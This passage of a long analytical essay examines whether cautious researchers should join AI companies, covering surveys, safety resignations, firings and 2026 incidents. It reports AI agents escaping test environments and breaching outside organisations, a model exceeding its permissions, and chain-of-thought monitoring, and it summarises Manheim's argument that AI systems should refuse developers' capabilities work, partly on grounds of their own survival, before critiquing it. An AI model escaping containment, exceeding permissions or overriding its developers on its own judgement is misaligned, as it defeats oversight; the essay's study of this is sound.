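People in or near the companies were about twice as likely as the wider profession to give a double-digit estimate, which, taken at face value, is the opposite of adverse selection. But Bensinger's question covered a broader range of bad outcomes, and he deliberately sampled people who studied long-term problems. A company can also employ an alarmed safety team alongside unworried engineers. And a survey answer may not reflect a settled belief, because someone who has never thought about extinction will still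 answer when asked.

No survey published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked the frontier companies' staff as a whole how dangerous they think their work is. No one appears to have asked the people who turned down job offers from those companies, and this group matters most for the adverse-selection argument.

### Selection or belief adaptation

Even a good survey of company staff would not show how they came to hold their views. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, unlike most philosophers. Believers may be drawn to the subject, or studying it may turn people into believers, and we cannot tell which from the number of believers alone. Similarly, staff at an AI company may be calm about AI because calm people are more likely to join, or because working there has calmed them (belief adaptation).

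Suppose a company makes offers to 100 people, whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe average 12%. The estimates of the 60 who accept average 9%, and those of the 40 who decline average 16.5%. After two years, the average among the 60 has fallen to 8%. Then 15 of them, whose estimates average 14%, leave, and the average among the remaining 45 is 6%.

A survey at that point would show the staff to be half as worried as the people who received offers. Entry accounts for three points of the six-point gap, belief adaptation for one and departures for two. Someone with only the survey could not work out this split, and could attribute the whole gap to any one of the three.

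To separate sorting from adaptation, researchers would need to ask people for their estimates when they receive an offer, whether or not they take it. They would then need to ask both groups again every year, and ask anyone who quits once more before they leave. The people who declined need to keep answering because news about AI also changes the views of people who have never worked at an AI company. The study of American workplaces and party politics, described earlier, could separate the two because it had records of where people worked and which party they had registered with, but no comparable record exists for opinions about AI.

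The distinction matters to a worried person who is thinking of joining. If the staff are calm because calm people applied, she can expect to keep her worry and perhaps act on it. If working there made them calm, it may do the same to her, and after two years the company may have gained little from hiring her instead of somebody else.

There are anecdotes of change in both directions. In the 2017 email to Musk and Altman, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions. They had not pressed the issue of who would control the technology because they thought their equity was good enough. They were then among the most safety-minded people in the field, and OpenAI was less than two years old.

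Others have grown more alarmed or disillusioned. 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, summarises *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They knew about the danger before they joined, and the article says it may have been why they joined. They later lost trust in the companies and the people who ran them. If that is right, these eight entered the field through advantageous selection and later left it.

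But eight people who quit and agreed to be interviewed cannot represent those who stayed. An article about departures would leave out anyone who was alarmed when they joined, gradually became less worried and stayed.

### Departures over safety

In 2024 OpenAI lost several safety researchers. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* names Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike among them, and quotes Leike as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike went to Anthropic and continued the same kind of research. Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist, founded a competitor. Kokotajlo started a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on policy, later founded AVERI, which works on independent audits of AI companies.

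Only Kokotajlo and Brundage stopped working for AI developers. Leike moved from one developer to another, so the number of people working on AI stayed the same. Suppose two companies each have 100 employees, 20 of whom are unusually careful, and ten careful people from the first swap places with ten other employees from the second. The careful share is now 10% at the first company and 30% at the second, while the industry average is still 20%. The swap makes catastrophe less likely if the second company is going to build the most dangerous systems, but more likely if either company could cause one and the first now has too few careful people to notice a problem.

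The adverse-selection argument usually concerns researchers whose own work does some harm, and the break-even calculation assumed that leaving might prevent that harm. If a safety researcher's work prevents harm, her departure has no such benefit. Suppose she prevents 1 unit of harm a year, and there is a 90% chance that the company replaces her with somebody who prevents 0.8. Her resignation then adds 0.28 units of expected harm a year, unless she does at least that much good elsewhere. The break-even calculation still applies to someone whose work makes AI more capable.

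Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, did the latter kind of work. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned that September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears* implies that he had left OpenAI over the same concerns. If so, he at first responded to them only by changing employers.

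By his own account, Coxon grew more worried while he worked in the field. He said in the magazine interview that the job had at first felt much like other mathematical research, and that he could leave the philosophical and strategic questions to other people. Before he resigned, he realised he might be truly afraid of the next model the company was going to train or, if not that one, the one after it.

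International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports how a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic compared them. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

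Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what people there believed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said that current models were not a threat of this kind, but that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), researchers had quit with similar warnings before, but this time key people still at the company endorsed the warning.

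Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger but made opposite choices, as Joy and Kurzweil had done. This counts against a simple model in which people join when their estimate of the harm is low enough. If Coxon described his colleagues correctly, some of them stay because they think the danger is great and expect worse people to run the race if they leave. But Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, and Hubinger works on safety, so we can't be sure from their statements what the typical engineer there believes.

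According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon feared that pressure to race would force people to cut corners, though he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He left the company two months before any of his shares would have vested.

Money may have kept other people in their jobs, or kept them quiet after leaving. 虎嗅网 reports that departing staff at AI companies may lose shares they have already earned unless they promise not to disparage the company. Anyone who accepted such terms would be missing from the public record of departures over safety.

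Coxon's resignation probably did not slow Anthropic's research, since a well-paid post at a leading company should attract many good applicants. His public warning was much harder to replace. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after his post, and that company heads added to that attention by calling for a slowdown. In the break-even calculation, such a warning counts as part of the good that an abstainer does after leaving. Joseph Rotblat was not free to give a public warning when he left Los Alamos.

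Some researchers left for reasons other than fear of losing control of AI. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind over Google's contract with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner's objection is similar to George's because both concern what a customer will do with the work. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, left in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in "peril". *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes a week that month in which several safety researchers publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic.

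Companies also dismiss people. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI fired three outspoken safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they were given no written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. They had been warning colleagues about new model designs that could be more capable but harder to understand or control. Whichever account is right, OpenAI now has three fewer people pressing that concern, and those who remain may be warier of discussing their work with outsiders. As with Oppenheimer, advising cautious people to stay would not have prevented this.

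AI companies seem to mind when people leave on principle. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that the companies are afraid their employees will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the staff they need. That fear would make little sense if the companies could easily replace everyone who left. Wiblin's claim is a judgement rather than a measurement, and he works for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that wants more outside pressure on the companies.

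### Carlsmith's case for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025, he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was taking a job at a company whose technology he thinks has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He would help design the document that describes how Claude should think and behave.

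He wrote that Anthropic itself might well cause human extinction or play an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any of them try. In his view, only the likelihood that someone else will build it anyway could justify the attempt.

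That is the replacement excuse, and he knows how easily people abuse it. His example is someone who says that others will build the technology anyway but really wants to be part of the action. His own case relies on two further claims. He believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading developer can do things that outsiders can't: study the most advanced models and share what it finds, set an example in testing for danger, and support regulation with some credibility. He doubts that Anthropic would do these things at a crippling cost to its business.

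He also argues that he could be right to work there even if the company did more harm than good. An employee normally strengthens whatever the organisation is doing, so working for a harmful one is usually harmful. But a particular job can counteract the harm, and he thinks some safety researchers at AI companies have jobs like that.

Carlsmith grants much of what his critics say:

- Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey the document he would be helping to write. He replies that obedient systems could also cause a catastrophe if their instructions were badly chosen.
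- People outside the companies may be better placed to campaign for a halt or slowdown. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but says that researchers also have to learn how to make AI safe, and that a company can support restraint from within.
- Anthropic already employs too large a share of the people who work on AI safety. He calls this a real concern and says that he is mostly just accepting the cost of adding to it.
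- His presence may lead people to trust the company too much. He wrote the essay partly to show how limited his endorsement is.
- The job may restrict what he says. He agreed with the company that it would approve only writing about his work there, but he expects informal pressure as well.

He also worries that the company will change what he believes. He published his main views before he joined, plans to keep talking to people who disagree, and intends to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave. He refused to promise that he would never agree more with his colleagues, since they might be right. Outsiders can read the estimate he made before he started work, which they can't do for almost anyone else at these companies. If he is much less worried in 2028, they will at least be able to see that his view has changed.

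He had the impression that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the median member of Anthropic's leadership or staff. This hints that even at a company known for its concern about safety, less worried people are more likely to join, or people become less worried after joining. But he had not yet started work there, and someone who has spent years writing about AI catastrophe would probably be more worried than the average employee of any company.

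Carlsmith hardly discusses who would take the job if he refused it. He argues that his background makes him especially well suited to it, so an equally good replacement might be hard to find. Much of his uncertainty is about what he could achieve elsewhere. He chose not to explain his thinking on that, so readers cannot fully check his conclusion.

One commenter said that Carlsmith fully justified not working at Anthropic in his essay and then concluded the opposite. The commenter thought he had overlooked an obvious alternative, working towards an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Another commenter replied that Carlsmith gave the objections less weight than his critic did.

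### The case against joining

Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, rejects the assumption that a safety researcher at an AI company prevents harm at all. He gives four reasons:

- Engineers are making AI systems more complex, and connecting them to more of the world, faster than anyone can invent general ways to contain them.
- Methods for inspecting and aligning a model also make it easier to sell, and research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them.
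- Competition changes the job. Managers can order a safety researcher to do other work or leave, and long hours among similarly paid colleagues can distort her judgement.
- A visible safety team helps a company to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers, which Ellen calls "safety-washing".

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. For example, Ellen heard third-hand that Google was making safety researchers spend some of their time preparing products, but says he could not confirm it.

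Safety research can help to sell products. Anthropic says that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was safety research and also generates economic value. According to Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the technique mattered little to overall progress and that others would increasingly have developed it anyway.

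Conjecture, an AI safety company, answered that a small early advance can speed up later ones, and that small contributions add up if every alignment researcher uses the same excuse. If 50 researchers each brought dangerous AI forward by one week, together they would bring it forward by nearly a year. Like the traders in the vaccine experiment, each could truthfully say that refusing would have made almost no difference.

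When asked why it would be worse for someone who cares about safety to hold one of these jobs than for someone else to, Ellen answered that he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join. He wanted the whole AI safety community to stop endorsing the companies, so that the public could see that it did not condone their work. He therefore wants the exchange of staff that the adverse-selection argument warns against, because he thinks careful people help a company most by making it respectable. Opponents of solar geoengineering made much the same argument about Harvard's experiment.

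A commenter replied with the adverse-selection argument and added that if careful people refused these jobs, the safety-washing would continue, only slightly less effectively. The commenter thought it was probably good for worried people to take even capabilities jobs. They would see more of what the company was building, and managers would find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a worried safety specialist.

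The commenter is probably right that companies can fill most of these posts, but they can't replace a well-known researcher's reputation as easily. When a well-known safety researcher joins a company, people who trust her may trust the company more. An unknown researcher could do the same experiments without having this effect. Ellen's advice therefore makes most sense for the few people whose reputations could affect trust in a company, and the commenter's makes most sense for most others. Carlsmith's reputation could have this effect, which is why his essay had to spend so long on what he was not endorsing.

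80,000 Hours also disagreed with Ellen and continued to list jobs at AI companies. Its representative wrote that such a job, even one outside safety, can be the best next step for some people. Ellen pointed to a passage in the charity's advice suggesting that moving faster could reduce the risk of less cautious projects entering the field. He replied that staff at all three leading companies could use the same argument against one another, and asked whether OpenAI's speed with ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects.

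The commenter expects a worried minority in a company to persuade its colleagues, while Ellen expects the colleagues, the pay and the workload to gradually weaken the minority's concern.

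## AI: whether cautious staff change what a company does

Replacing careful employees with careless ones makes an AI company more dangerous only if the careful ones would have changed something. Many of their changes, such as an extra test or a blunter memo, must be too small for outsiders to see. Outsiders can examine only the larger events: the 2023 fight over who would run OpenAI, and the accidents, pauses and petitions of 2026.

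### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) called the two responses open to a dissatisfied member of an organisation "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (speaking up to fix the problem). One of his examples is a declining state school. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses its most effective critics. Because the school doesn't depend on fees, it has little reason to win them back. Hirschman wrote that voice was "fatally weakened" when the most quality-conscious customers, or the most valuable members, left.

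The possibility of leaving can also give researchers' objections more weight, because managers listen to people they might lose. Suppose delaying a model for a month would cost a company $100 million, and each researcher who quit would cost it $2 million. The company could ignore one researcher's threat to quit, but it would do better to accept the delay if more than 50 were certain to leave. If managers believed that only a quarter of those threatening to quit would do so, more than 200 would have to make the threat before the delay was worthwhile.

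A worried engineer who is easy to replace has little leverage when she threatens to leave, so she has to rely on persuasion. This is a difficulty for the advice that she should stay because somebody less careful would take her job, since that advice assumes she is easy to replace. Staff who are hard to replace have the most leverage, but their departure would also do the most to reduce the amount of dangerous work.

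Hirschman noted that emigrants to America could stop caring about Europe's troubles. Someone who quits an AI company because she fears extinction can't escape that risk by leaving, so she has a reason to keep arguing from outside, as Jacob Coxon did after leaving Anthropic. Hirschman also expected people who had given up a lot to join something to put off admitting their doubts, and then to speak up with unusual force. If that is true of researchers who gave up other careers to join a safety-minded company, its staff may look content until shortly before they revolt.

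### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had played a major part in the decision. Within days, 745 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it, and apologised. Altman returned on 22 November with a mostly new board.

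The old board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it could not run a laboratory with only 25 people left. The staff's threat to leave was credible because nearly everyone had made it and they had other jobs available. Microsoft had already hired Altman to lead a research team, and the letter said Microsoft had posts for all of them. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the staff did not bring it about alone.

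This was not simply a victory of commerce over safety. The board's public complaint was about Altman's honesty, and the interim chief executive it appointed denied that the board had dismissed him over a specific disagreement about safety, though Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors explained so little at the time that many employees may have thought they were saving the company from the board's mistake.

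The 745 employees who signed also had personal reasons to back Altman. Employees hoped to sell shares in a pending deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Toner said that many feared retaliation if they did not back him.

Still, the crisis suggests that a few cautious people at the top cannot restrain a company whose workforce is against them. If 250 employees had sided with the board, it would have kept enough people to run a sizeable laboratory, and the threat to leave would have been much weaker. So who fills the ordinary jobs may matter more than an argument about single posts implies. But one more cautious recruit would have made little difference, because 745 of 771 employees would still have opposed the board.

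### Broken pledges and pauses in 2026

The 2026 decisions are harder to interpret, because nobody published a vote and most of the information comes from the companies or from people in dispute with them.

| Event | Sign of staff influence | Other likely causes | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | None in public | Fear of falling behind | The policy itself |
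| OpenAI admits outside investigators (August) | Staff argued for more access | Public calls for an inquiry | Staff and OpenAI |
| Both companies pause some work (August and September) | Staff investigated the incidents | Legal risk, bad publicity | The companies |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Internal tests found the fault | A model too unreliable to sell | Press report |
| Both promise access for outside evaluators (September) | A petition and a resignation | Public alarm, rivalry | The companies |

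Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. The 2023 version committed it to plan for a pause in training and to manage its finances so that it could afford one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the February revision dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

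Commercial interest is the obvious explanation, since a company loses more by pausing when rivals are close behind. But by Coxon's account, this company's staff best understood the danger, and a careful employee could also have supported the change. The policy's reasoning, that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if others paused, is the adverse-selection argument applied to companies. The revision might mean that the careful staff lost, or that they had come to believe this reasoning, and Anthropic has published nothing that settles which.

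OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious accidents despite employing careful people. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes similar failures at Anthropic, in misconfigured tests going back to April.

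OpenAI later replayed the record of the Hugging Face attack through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is OpenAI's own, and the company built the system knowing what it had to catch. But if the result is even roughly right, a workable precaution existed and the company had not taken it.

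Some OpenAI employees had been asking for tighter security for years, mainly because they feared that outsiders could steal the company's technology. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who say that staff began raising these concerns with the company's leaders and board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some thought that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

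In August, the month after the attack, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of the newspaper's sources. The timing suggests that the public disaster achieved more than years of complaints. The complaints may still have helped, since managers who want better security need employees who already know what is wrong. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed that its security programme was working.

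#### Why the companies paused

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks in August. The company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had dropped its written pledge six months earlier, so the pledge was evidently not necessary for a pause.

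In September another OpenAI model in training exploited a fault in the network settings and reached the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then said it was pausing other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models.

Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

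No law seems to have forced these decisions, though a company whose software breaks into other people's computers has good reason to fear lawsuits and regulators. Commercial interest explains the shelving fairly well, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. It explains the training pauses less well, because they delayed the company in a race with its competitors. The pauses were also short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, in the first days of September.

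The pauses all followed accidents that might also have stopped a company with less careful staff. Careful staff could have made more difference one step earlier, because somebody had to design the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, take the results seriously and report them to people who wanted to ship the product. A team that thought the danger exaggerated might have written easier tests, and outsiders would then have seen an ordinary release. This makes the influence of careful staff hard to measure.

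OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes protections at every stage, from sealed environments during research to alignment tests and close monitoring of models in internal use. This too is the company's own description, and OpenAI has not yet had to maintain these protections when it badly wanted to match a rival's release.

### Influence through outsiders

The best evidence that worried employees changed something in 2026 concerns what the public learned about the July attack. Hindustan Times, carrying a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports disagreement inside OpenAI over how much access to give METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers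 OpenAI later fired, warned that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR.

METR's report revealed the scale of the attack and shocked Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic days later with his public warning. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then endorsed "pacing" the most advanced research. On 12 September Altman also said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

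A less worried person in Korbak's position might have given METR the minimum, and the rest might not have happened. But other pressures favored the same outcome. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had publicly urged an investigation. The evidence for Korbak's role is also largely his own account.

#### The petition

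More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories were at OpenAI and that Jasmine Wang, another of the fired researchers, coined the term "pacing".

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026, so roughly 9% signed the petition, compared with 97% for the letter that brought Altman back. Some of the others may have agreed but kept quiet, and some may never have considered the question. Even so, the petition is one of the few public signs of how many employees want the whole field to slow down.

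The two letters also asked for very different things. The 2023 board could meet the staff's demand by resigning, but no single employer could deliver the international slowdown the petition called for, so an executive could endorse the idea without giving anything up. A slowdown that bound every company might suit the leading ones, which spend heavily to stay ahead of each other. The executives changed their language after the petition, but also after the attack, the METR report and Coxon's resignation, so nobody can isolate the petition's effect.

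#### Monitoring how models reason

Staff seem to have had more success changing what OpenAI's leaders say than changing its models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. They used it to investigate the July attack. By August, Mikita Balesni (the third of the fired researchers) and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that would hide this reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

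OpenAI's research leaders now agree that keeping models easy to monitor requires a commitment from the whole industry. But Korbak and colleagues write that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and that Korbak had been looking for the cause of a decline in OpenAI's latest models. If hidden reasoning makes a model more capable, a company falls behind if it is the only one to avoid it, so employees who persuade their own company still need its rivals to agree.

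#### The firings

OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers is relevant to voice because two of them had been working with outsiders. The company was investigating a leak about its models' design. Hindustan Times reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

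Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI denied this in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said its inquiry had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, but it has not published the evidence.

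The three researchers say that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This is second-hand testimony from people with a grievance, but it is plausible, because employees who are unsure what is allowed will tend to avoid even some things that are. The three asked OpenAI to write down how its staff may work with outside organisations.

OpenAI also had a real reason to tighten its secrecy. On 13 October the US Justice Department said federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Some careful employees had spent years asking for better security, while others needed to share information with independent safety groups. Strict secrecy rules satisfy the first group but put the second at risk of dismissal. An engineer who never speaks to outsiders is unlikely to break them. A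 company with such rules could therefore lose its worried staff even if its managers have nothing against worry, much as opposition to geoengineering stopped the projects that had agreed to ask permission.

### Comparing Anthropic and OpenAI

If cautious staff change what a company does, Anthropic should behave better than OpenAI when both face the same choice. The access they give outside evaluators is a reasonable test. Anthropic made its commitment first and by early October had announced a deal giving METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, including offices and internal tools. OpenAI had run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, but METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. On 9 October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

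Anthropic was ahead by only weeks, and it too told staff not to share details of its models' architecture. The two companies' other conduct differs less clearly. Both publish reports on how they tested their main models, both had agents that broke into real organisations, and both paused some of their work afterwards.

Even a large difference would be hard to attribute to the staff. The two companies have different founders, customers and investors, and any of these could affect both whom a company hires and how it behaves. A reputation for safety also helps sell AI to cautious businesses, so some of Anthropic's conduct may have a commercial motive.

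Imitation creates the opposite problem. On the day Amodei published Anthropic's commitment, Altman promised to match it. If the more careful company leads its rival to adopt the same practices, comparing the two will show no effect, even though the effect is largest in that case. The comparison has a similar problem if worried staff move from one company to the other and take their standards with them.

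Incident counts can also mislead, because a careful company looks harder for incidents and may admit more of them. Suppose one company has five serious incidents in a year and finds four, while another has ten and finds three. If both publish everything they find, the safer company appears to have the worse record.

### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that AI companies need people to do their research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, used its own models to rate who had led it, so the figure is rough.

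Automation first weakens the effect of researchers refusing to work. Suppose 10% of a company's researchers stop work and nobody replaces them. If people lead all the research, the company loses 10% of it. If AI systems lead 26% of the research and continue working, the company loses about 7.4%, and if they lead 90%, it loses 1%. If the AI systems can also take over the abandoned work, the company may lose almost nothing. Replaceability in the break-even calculation is then nearly 100%, and the harm a replacement does depends on how carefully an AI system works.

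Automation also weakens employees' threats to refuse work. In 2023 OpenAI's employees could overrule its board because the company would have been almost empty without them. A company that needed only a few dozen people to direct its AI systems could pay those few very well and ignore everyone else. It would also have fewer human witnesses to anything that went wrong.

Care matters less for a similar reason. An engineer who used to write and check her own experiments may now skim the output of many agents, so her good habits affect less of the work. Influence could instead become concentrated. If ten people direct work that a hundred used to do, each has more influence and it matters more whether they are the careful ones, but managers would choose them and might well choose for speed.

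#### Should AI systems refuse?

If refusal by people is becoming less effective, perhaps AI systems could refuse too. Manheim makes this case in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, largely addressing near-future AI systems. He argues that the groups that speed up fastest will also do the least to make their systems safe, so anyone who helps them, human or AI, makes a dangerous race worse.

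He then appeals to the interests such a system might have. The company will probably discard a model once it has helped to build its successor. A model that cares more about its values than its survival cannot be sure that the successor will share them. Even a model indifferent to people should not welcome their loss of control, because it is possible that nobody else would gain control, and an unrestrained scramble among AI systems could be almost as bad for those systems as for people. Manheim concludes that systems able to choose their research should refuse anything that is not overwhelmingly about safety.

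He thinks the argument will have little effect on current systems, which lack the necessary independence. But a system must understand strategy and incentives to direct its own research, and he expects a system with that understanding to see why speeding up is self-defeating.

Manheim concedes several weaknesses. A company can keep trying until its model complies, or punish refusal in training. The systems may be unable to coordinate, and they may face local rewards for dangerous work, just as people do.

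The first of these may be close to fatal, because it is adverse selection with very little to slow it down. An employer who wants unscrupulous staff has to find them, and the scrupulous candidates can still work elsewhere, but a developer can train the scruples out of a model and then run thousands of copies. Within one company, coordination might be easier than Manheim fears, since copies of the same model will usually respond alike to the same request. Coordination between companies would be much harder, and if only the most safety-minded company's models refused, its less careful rivals would gain ground.

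There is also a safety objection to a model rejecting its developers' research plans on its own judgement, because the model is to that extent outside their control and its judgement could be wrong. It might refuse work that would have made its successor safer, since safety and capabilities research overlap and even people disagree about where the line falls. Open refusal at least lets the developers see the disagreement and answer it. A model that pretended to help while doing poor work would be harder to tell from a faulty or hostile one, and OpenAI built its new monitoring to catch behaviour that departs from what its developers intended.

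## Ways to counter the effect

The adverse-selection argument depends on all five of its claims, so making any one of them false is enough to counter the effect. Worried researchers can abstain together, leaving nobody to take their places. Employers and lawmakers can make it easier for worried people to stay in a dangerous field. Governments and funders can require the same precautions from everyone, so that it matters less who does the work, or they can spend money to change who wants to do it. Some of these remedies interfere with each other.

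### Abstaining together

An employer can usually replace one researcher who refuses, but not if the possible replacements also refuse. The researchers therefore need a way to reach a common decision. Bostrom and colleagues proposed one, the principle of conformity, to counter the unilateralist's curse. Under this principle, anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by just enough to offset the curse.

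Their 2013 draft gives three ways to follow the principle. People can share their evidence and reasoning until they agree. They can lower their estimates, as sensible bidders do at an auction, without talking to each other. Or they can keep their opinions but defer to the group when they act, by obeying existing laws and customs or by holding a vote. If a vote is impractical, each person can guess how it would go and act on that.

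Sharing evidence worked for mirror life, where many of the people building the technology changed their minds. It fails when well-informed people still disagree, and it is dangerous when the evidence is itself hazardous, such as the recipe for a pathogen. Researchers can also defer to other people's judgment without agreeing with it. After complaints that two studies in the early 2000s could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers and take outside advice on the riskiest ones, although no law required it.

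Voting can work very well in theory. In the earlier example of five people considering an action whose true value is −1, the chance that somebody acts is 58% if each decides alone, but only 3% if a majority has to approve. Even the draft's illustrative rule of letting the tallest person decide would cut the chance to 16%, because height is unrelated to optimism.

Conforming to the majority could block good research, but the risk is small if experts don't share a bias. If the action's true value were +1, the same majority vote would wrongly reject it only 3% of the time. If everyone shared a prejudice that lowered their estimates by 1.5, however, the vote would reject the good action 83% of the time, whereas if people were free to act alone, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of them went ahead. Voting therefore suits questions on which experts err in different directions, and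 it would have changed nothing at the 2019 mirror-life meeting, where everybody was enthusiastic.

Bostrom and colleagues also worried that conformity would help groups that are already powerful. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which conformity would help hold together even though society would like to see it collapse. Similarly, a pact among the leading AI companies to slow down could improve safety but also protect their lead over newcomers.

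#### Pledges that wait for others

The moratorium on recombinant DNA asked scientists to give up some of their own experiments. Open letters are easier to organise because they usually ask less of signatories. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter lists 31,810 signatories, most of whom had no power to pause any training themselves. No leading company paused in response.

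People who sign a conditional pledge agree to make a sacrifice only once enough others have promised to do the same. Suppose a field has 60 posts, and each person in one does 1 unit of harm a year. Another 20 qualified people would take a post if one opened up, but they are less careful and would each do 1.5 units a year.

| Staff who leave | Replacements hired | Posts left empty | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
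| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 65 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

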